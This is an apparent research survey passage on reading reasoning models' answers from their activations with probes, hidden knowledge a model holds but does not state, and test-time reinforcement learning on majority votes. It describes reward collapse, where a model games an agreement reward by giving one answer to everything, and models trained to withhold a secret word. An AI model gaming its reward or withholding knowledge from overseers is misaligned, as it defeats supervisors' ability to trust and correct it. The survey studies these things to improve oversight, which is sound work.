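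Long reasoning on an easy benchmark can still be useful. On a question about Python, R1 initially favoured the wrong answer, and the probe was 90 percent confident in it. R1 then identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and its text and activations moved away from that answer at about the same time. Across MMLU-Redux, moments of reconsidering, backtracking or sudden insight were less than half as frequent per step in the 215 consistently confident responses as in the rest. The researchers found no reliable order between these moments and shifts in the probe's confidence, with the text changing first in some cases and the activations in others.

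### Why a single token was not enough

In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's answers to MMLU-Redux with only 31.9 percent accuracy, barely above chance, while an attention probe reached 88.0 percent. Both figures are averages over every position in the response, so neither measures what is readable before the reasoning starts. The low linear score is consistent with the results of Cox and colleagues, because their linear probes always read the same token in nearly identical prompts, while this one had to work at any point in a long text. The model seems to store its current answer at certain tokens, and a probe that doesn't read those tokens will usually miss it.

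To check that the attention probe was not computing the answers itself, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it performed at chance. This control proves little, because random labels contain nothing that would help with new questions, so any probe trained on them should fail, however much computation it can do. A comparison between layers is more convincing. In R1, the attention probes worked from about layer 20 onwards but failed on earlier layers, which contain the same question in a less processed form. If the probes were solving the questions themselves, they should have had some success on those layers too. In GPT-OSS, the probes did have some success on a few of the earliest layers, which is harder to explain.

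If a probe can tell when the model has settled on an answer, the system can stop reasoning at that point. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* gives savings of up to 80 percent of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The detailed results for R1 give savings of 68 percent on MMLU-Redux and 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with 97 percent of the original accuracy on both. The figures may differ because they come from different confidence thresholds. Both sets show larger savings on MMLU-Redux, where the questions need less reasoning, but even on GPQA-Diamond the model wrote a substantial part of its text after the probe could read the answer.

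### Larger models, earlier answers

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four of the smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces. The table gives the best probe's percent accuracy, again averaged over the whole response.

| Model | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 55.4 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 64.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 71.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 73.4 |
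| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 88.0 |

Probes could predict larger models' answers earlier in the reasoning. R1's probe was accurate almost from the beginning, while the smallest model's probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half. Probes for the three mid-sized models had similar accuracy at the start. The researchers suggest that a larger model stores more knowledge in its weights and so has less to work out on questions that mainly test recall.

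This comparison is between models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that distillation makes answers readable earlier. All four students had already learned from R1's traces, and the study does not include the Qwen models they started from. R1 differs from its students in size and architecture and, unlike them, went through reinforcement learning. The probes were also unreliable for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, working on some layers but failing on many others. Boppana and colleagues suspect that probe training was unstable, so small differences between the middle rows mean little.

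### Predicting success without the answer

Some probes predict whether a model will get a question right. They can work even when nothing in the network corresponds to the answer, just as a student who never studied a topic can predict getting a question about it wrong without knowing the answer.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained such probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used algebra questions, olympiad problems and problems from Chinese school exams, and chose them so that each model solved exactly half with written reasoning. Before the model had written any tokens, the probes predicted success with 60 to 76.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

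Much of this signal is in the wording of the problem. Afzal and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, to predict success from the text alone, and its accuracy was 53.5 to 69.1 percent. The probes did better on all six combinations of model and problem set, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Text alone can reveal a problem's topic and likely difficulty. The probes were also small neural networks with three hidden layers, so they could combine such clues in ways a linear probe can't.

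On the olympiad problems, information about whether Llama would succeed was available long before the model could give the answer. The probe was as accurate before the first token (76.4 percent) as after the complete response (75.9 percent). To check whether the model already had the answer at the start, Afzal and colleagues interrupted its reasoning and asked for the answer in two or three words. After 30 percent of the reasoning, 18 of 100 answers were correct, about the same as with no written reasoning (17.7 percent) and far below the 50 percent Llama reached with all of it. The interruption itself caused some of the shortfall, since even after 99 percent of the reasoning only 33 answers were correct.

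*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports a stronger signal slightly later. David gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success with 76 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.84. Two simple alternatives, the model's uncertainty about its next token and the length of the text so far, reached an AUC of at most 0.59, alone or together.

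Difficulty again explains a large part of this result. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5 percent of the time, with an AUC of about 0.77. The probe is no more accurate than this rule, but its AUC is higher because it also separates solved from unsolved problems within each group. Its AUC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. David also capped responses at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached the cap. For some of these, the probe may have been predicting whether the model would finish within the cap.

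David contrasts his study with *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025), which applied linear probes at the end of the question, before any reasoning. According to David, those probes predicted success better than chance on trivia questions but did less well on mathematics. He applied his own probe after a few tokens of reasoning, but he also used a different model and different problems, so the difference in results does not show how much those tokens contributed.

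A reliable predictor of success could help a system decide when to reason for longer or ask a person. Such a predictor does not move the probe-readable frontier, because that requires the answer itself. Yes-or-no questions are a partial exception, because if one probe predicts that a model will answer "yes" and another predicts that the model will be wrong, together they point to "no". With four options, they would rule out only one.

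### Facts a model holds but does not state

The probes so far mostly predict what a model will say or whether it will be right, but a different design can show that a model has information it fails to output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures knowledge of a fact by K. To compute K, each correct answer to a question is paired with each incorrect one, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is much like an AUC for the answers to a single question. The paper compares scores based on the model's output with those from a linear probe. The output scores include the probability of generating an answer and the probability of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The probe reads the model's activations on the question together with a proposed answer. The paper defines a model as having hidden knowledge if the probe's K is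 clearly higher than that of every output score.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
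| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones. The probe's highest score is only 0.465, so a supervisor who accepted answers above 0.5 would reject all six. The useful information is in how the probe ranks the answers, so the supervisor would need a list of candidates.

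Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent higher for Gemma. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9 percent of questions, none of the samples was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one once the researchers added it to the list. The figure was 7.2 percent when they counted only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

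In these cases the probe-readable frontier is ahead of the direct-answer frontier, but in a limited sense. The probe recognizes a correct answer it is given, which is easier than reading the answer from the question alone. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the correct answer whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0 percent. The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the output scores involved no training. The questions require only recall, so the results don't show that a probe can recognize a conclusion the model has yet to work out.

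Probes can also read intermediate results from a model that fails at the task. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that, in a bracket-matching task, a probe on Gemma 2 9B identified the number of unclosed brackets with 82 percent accuracy, although the model got none of the final answers right. The probe read this number at the end of each written step, so the text may already have contained it. Even if the model had tracked the brackets itself, a supervisor would have learned only the intermediate count, not the final answer.

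### The missing before-and-after experiment

None of these studies probes the same model before and after internalization, so none can show whether removing written steps makes an answer readable sooner. Two studies come closest. Bai and colleagues compared a multiplication network that had internalized its steps with another that had never learned to multiply. The medical model study measured one model before and after training, but that training taught it to write out its reasoning, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to its own answer.

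The five-cups task would suit a direct test. A program can generate any number of instruction lists and work out which cup ends up first, guessing is right one time in five, and the length of the list is a natural scale of difficulty. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Take a model that solves long lists when it writes out each state. At every length, measure its accuracy with written steps, its accuracy when it has to answer in one word, and the accuracy of a linear probe at the last token before the answer. The probe's labels should be the correct answers, whatever the model says.
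2. Train one copy by gradually deleting the written steps. Train a second copy on the same lists with only the answers, and a third with all the steps left in.
3. Repeat all the measurements on new lists, with newly trained probes of the same design.

The invented figures below, in percent, show three possible results for the first copy on lists of eight instructions.

| Result | Probe, before | Direct answer, before | Probe, after | Direct answer, after |
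|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network learns the calculation | 21 | 20 | 85 | 84 |
| The network learns to output a result it already had | 80 | 20 | 85 | 84 |
| The network learns the calculation but does not use it | 21 | 20 | 85 | 30 |

Direct answers improve equally in the first two rows, so a test without probes could not tell them apart. Of these two, only the first shows training giving a supervisor new information to read with a probe. In the third row, a supervisor who uses probes gains far more than someone who relies on the model's direct answers.

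The other two copies help identify the cause. If the probe improves just as much on the copy trained only on answers, the written steps were unnecessary for the improvement. If it improves on the copy that kept all its steps, training on written reasoning makes answers readable earlier as a side effect. Many people want to know whether this happens in R1 and the models distilled from it. The probes should fail on the first layer. If they succeed there, they are probably doing some of the calculation themselves. Copying activations between lists with different answers, as in the chess and multiplication studies, would show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

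Two more tests matter for supervision. The researchers should apply the old probe to the newly trained model to see whether the answer is still stored in the same form, because a probe that stops working after every round of training is hard to rely on. They should also train a probe on short lists and test it on longer ones. A program can label lists of any length, but a person supervising an advanced system would have correct labels only for questions people can already answer, and would need the probe for the rest.

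## Self-training on majority votes: questions with no answer key

Training on the results of reasoning requires a way to select the good results. A game of Go has a winner, and STaR and DeepSeek-R1 used problems with known answers. But a supervisor most needs to read a model's latent knowledge on questions that have no winner or known answer. For these, researchers can sample many answers from the model and use the majority vote as the label. Yu and colleagues filtered their training data for consistency in a similar way, but only once, before training. Newer methods repeat the vote at every training step, so the labels change as the model changes.

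### Votes as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing their answers. Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
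4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the responses makes the rewarded ones more likely, using the same comparison within a group as DeepSeek-R1.

The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent before and after training. AMC is another set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
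| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no-think | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The models did more than learn to give their original majority answer at the first attempt. On AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up more than 20 points more accurate than its original 16-way vote. But some of the gains may have little to do with the votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

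TTRL also shortened the responses. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 2,339 to 624 tokens while its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent. On the hardest, length fell from 1,751 to 985 tokens and accuracy rose from 22.3 to 39.2 percent. The untrained model wrote most on the easiest problems, so much of the text that training removed was probably unnecessary. The trained model still reasons in writing, and these results don't measure its direct answers.

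Training worked even when most of the labels were wrong. At the start, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was correct on only 37 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". For example, three of 16 responses might agree on a wrong answer, while two are correct and the other 11 each give a different wrong answer. The label is then wrong, but those 11 responses still correctly get a reward of 0, so 11 of the 16 rewards are correct.

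That percentage can be misleading, though. In this example, only a wrong answer gets positive rewards, and the two correct responses get the same reward as the 11 other wrong responses.

### A nine-to-seven vote

Lucky hits disappear when the votes concentrate on two answers. Suppose that nine of 16 responses give 42 and seven give the correct answer, 36. The wrong responses each get a reward of 1 and the correct ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so each wrong response has an advantage of +0.88 and each correct one has −1.13. With an answer key, both advantages would have the opposite sign, so training on the majority vote pushes the model toward 42 and away from 36.

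Training on a wrong answer also makes it more likely to win the next vote. If the model gives 42 with probability 9/16, that answer wins the next 16-way vote about 69 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If training raises the probability to 65 percent, it wins about 89 percent of the time. Once all 16 responses agree, the question no longer provides any signal that could reverse the mistake. The weights now favour the chains of thought that lead to 42, so the model needs fewer attempts to reach the wrong answer. Someone who sampled 16 responses before training would have seen the correct answer seven times, and afterwards would probably never see it.

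Which answer wins depends partly on luck. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this in questions with single-token answers. In the simplest version of their model, each answer a has its own score, and one vote changes that score by η · ξ_a, where η is the step size and

ξ_a = (N_a / G) · (1[a = L] − f)

Here G is the number of responses, N_a is the number that give answer a, L is the majority answer and f is its share of the votes. The term 1[a = L] is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others. In the nine-to-seven vote, ξ is 9/16 × 7/16, or about +0.25, for the wrong answer and about −0.25 for the correct one. If the correct answer had won nine to seven, the scores would have moved equally far in the opposite direction.

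If two answers start close together, the chance that the one behind eventually wins is approximately

P(Y > ζ₀ / (σ √η))

where Y is a standard normal variable, ζ₀ is the initial difference between the two scores and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Smaller training steps make it less likely that the trailing answer wins, because the noise averages out over more votes. They therefore help when the initial majority is right and do harm when it is wrong. In a real network, training on one answer also changes the scores of others, which can shift the odds considerably.

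Hwang and colleagues treat an answer as locked in when its probability reaches 95 percent. On the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, no other answer overtook any of the 1,792 locked-in answers.

### What happens in longer training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward on large training sets and tested the model on other problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On two of the three training sets, this reward worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving.

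When the reward measures only agreement between responses, giving the same answer to every question is an optimal strategy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) documents a very clear case in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose average reward jumped from 1.354 to 1.996 just as its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text and then gave the final answer "1" to almost every question, which was correct for about 2.4 percent of them.

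A model can also lose correct answers while its average score improves, which is harder to notice than such a collapse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models got worse on 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent from scratch. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8 percent of MATH-500 problems, although its average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. The improvement came mostly from problems the model could already solve some of the time.

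Stronger models suffered much less. Qwen3-4B, which already answered most MATH-500 problems reliably, got worse on only 0.8 percent of them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. The method is therefore least reliable on the questions where a supervisor needs it most.

Results on small sets of questions are mixed. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and suggest that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem and then had nothing more to learn. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, report that small sets can prevent collapse even when all the initial majority answers are wrong. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)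 describes a small Qwen model whose majority answers on AIME 2025 were nearly all wrong initially. During training, its responses became almost unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero.

He et al. argue that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence all sharpen its initial preferences. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such method, and the timing depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched correctness.

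### Remedies and what they require

One remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so correct answers for 1 percent of the DAPO problems were enough to choose a stopping point. They also kept training stable, with similar accuracy, by taking all the labels from the original model's votes, but this preserves every mistake in those votes. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. They could identify easy problems without an answer key by checking how often the model's answers agreed, but a supervisor usually needs help with the hard ones.

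Other methods change the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a positive reward only when one answer clearly dominates, which should exclude a nine-to-seven vote. *Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the reward from directly reinforcing the final answer's tokens, so training acts on the reasoning before them.

Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a question changes. While that answer is unstable, they reduce its reward and give a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. In the nine-to-seven case, the correct answer would qualify. They also skip many updates on questions whose majority answer has changed repeatedly and then settled. For Llama 3.2 3B, the method reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.1 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 15.6 percent under ordinary TTRL.

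These changes can protect a correct answer that still gets some votes. But if all 16 responses give the same wrong answer from the start, the votes look the same as they would if the answer were correct, and detecting the error takes outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks the votes with a tool, and He and colleagues report steady improvement on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Many questions that matter for supervision have no such check.

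### Wrong votes that cancel

Wilson and colleagues are more optimistic about wrong labels. Each training step adds up the weight changes from many questions and applies the total to one set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, and the overall harm depends on how the errors from different questions add up.

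If v_1 to v_B are the error vectors from B questions, the squared length of their sum is

‖Σ v_i‖² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ)

where s² is their average squared length and ρ is their average alignment. With B = 100 and s = 1, the sum has a length of 10 if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 100 if they all point the same way (ρ = 1). The useful part of the training signal does point partly the same way on different questions. In a large enough batch, it outgrows unrelated errors, however common they are.

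For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the alignment of the errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards, compared with 0.007 to 0.022 for the changes suggested by correct labels. The full update still made the correct answer more likely on 82 percent of 76 questions with a wrong majority in the first batch. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted correct labels. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, randomly reversing 20 percent of the rewards left the expected direction of training unchanged, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine similarity to the correct direction to 0.29.

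The benefit carried over to new questions. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as new samples from an unchanged model would produce. Training on votes raised majority accuracy on all 500 problems from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, still well short of the 84.5 percent reached by training on correct answers.

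Weak-to-strong generalization gives a similar reason for optimism, because GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's labels was more accurate than the labels themselves. In both cases, a model can learn what the labels have in common without learning every mistake in them.

Whether training on majority votes works depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model has the same misconception about many questions, or when training returns to the same questions until errors accumulate. Their run used large batches and lasted only 20 steps, whereas TTRL went through the AIME 2024 problems 80 times. This may explain much of why their results differ from Lin and colleagues'. Using fresh, varied questions reduces the risk from repetition but can't correct a misconception that affects most of the questions.

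### Two kinds of reporter

Majority votes also create a problem for anyone training a probe. In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reporter, the component that answers people's questions about a predictor. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into terms people can understand. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe from the available evidence. If a thief has stolen a diamond and tampered with the camera watching it, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

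A probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks human belief fit the training data equally well if the data includes only situations that people judge correctly. Majority votes create the same ambiguity between the truth and the model's usual conclusion. When the majority is right, a probe trained on the votes could be tracking either one. When the majority is wrong, as in the nine-to-seven example, the labels favour the probe that predicts the model's conclusion. A supervisor with no answer key may have no other labels for training the probe, so the same mistake can enter both the model and the tool meant to check it.

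Self-training should also make that conclusion easier to predict. Before training, the model in the example answers 42 in some responses and 36 in others, so even an ideal probe that reads the activations before reasoning begins can't reliably predict each answer. After training, the model almost always answers 42, so a probe that predicts 42 will nearly always match its answer. The collapsed model in *Don't Peek at the Answer* is the extreme case. A predictor that ignored the activations and always returned 1 would match that model's answers almost perfectly, but it would give the correct answer to about 2.4 percent of questions.

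The effect on probes is inferred from what the models write. Given this effect, a rise in probe accuracy after self-training is evidence of more readable knowledge only if the researchers measure accuracy against independently verified answers.

### Recovering the truth from quirky models

A probe can still find the truth in a model that gives wrong answers, at least under favourable conditions. Mallen and colleagues tested this directly with "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions each, including arithmetic, geography, science and the sentiment of reviews.

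In their most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a supervisor who can verify only easy answers and can't trust the model on hard questions. Like Burns and colleagues, they measured success by the performance gap recovered, here calculated from AUCs. The floor, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, averaged 0.53, and the ceiling, a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap. In the easier test, which changed the name but not the difficulty, it recovered 89 percent.

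This method runs the model on each question twice, once with "true" attached and once with "false" (a contrast pair), and applies a linear probe to the activations from both runs. Two methods that find a direction without labels recovered 54 percent when they used only Alice's easy questions. Adding the other questions, including Bob's hard ones, reduced this to 15 percent for one method and 36 percent for the other.

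Probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that achieved at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over chance on the type of question used for training. If the best AUC was 0.90, for example, they took the first layer with at least 0.88. A supervisor can apply this rule without knowing the answers to Bob's questions.

They also built a detector for outputs that might be unreliable. It learned the usual pattern of probe scores across the layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged large departures from it. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. Such a warning can be useful even if the probe can't supply the right answer.

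Later work looks for information that a model withholds. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

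A model trained on wrong majority votes may be harder to probe than the quirky models. Training rewarded the quirky models for correct answers whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, so they had to keep computing those answers. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules, and the questions only required judging whether a proposed answer was true or false. Training on a wrong majority rewards the same mistake every time the question appears, and no version of the prompt rewards the correct answer. The network might still represent the correct answer in its middle layers, or it might stop computing it.

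Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by running TTRL on questions whose answers they know but withhold from the model. They would train probes on correct answers to other questions, before and after TTRL, and test them on the questions where training entrenched a wrong majority answer. If the probe trained after TTRL still picked out the correct answer, the knowledge would have survived in a form that a probe can read. If it picked out the majority answer or neither, a supervisor could no longer rely on such a probe to correct the vote.
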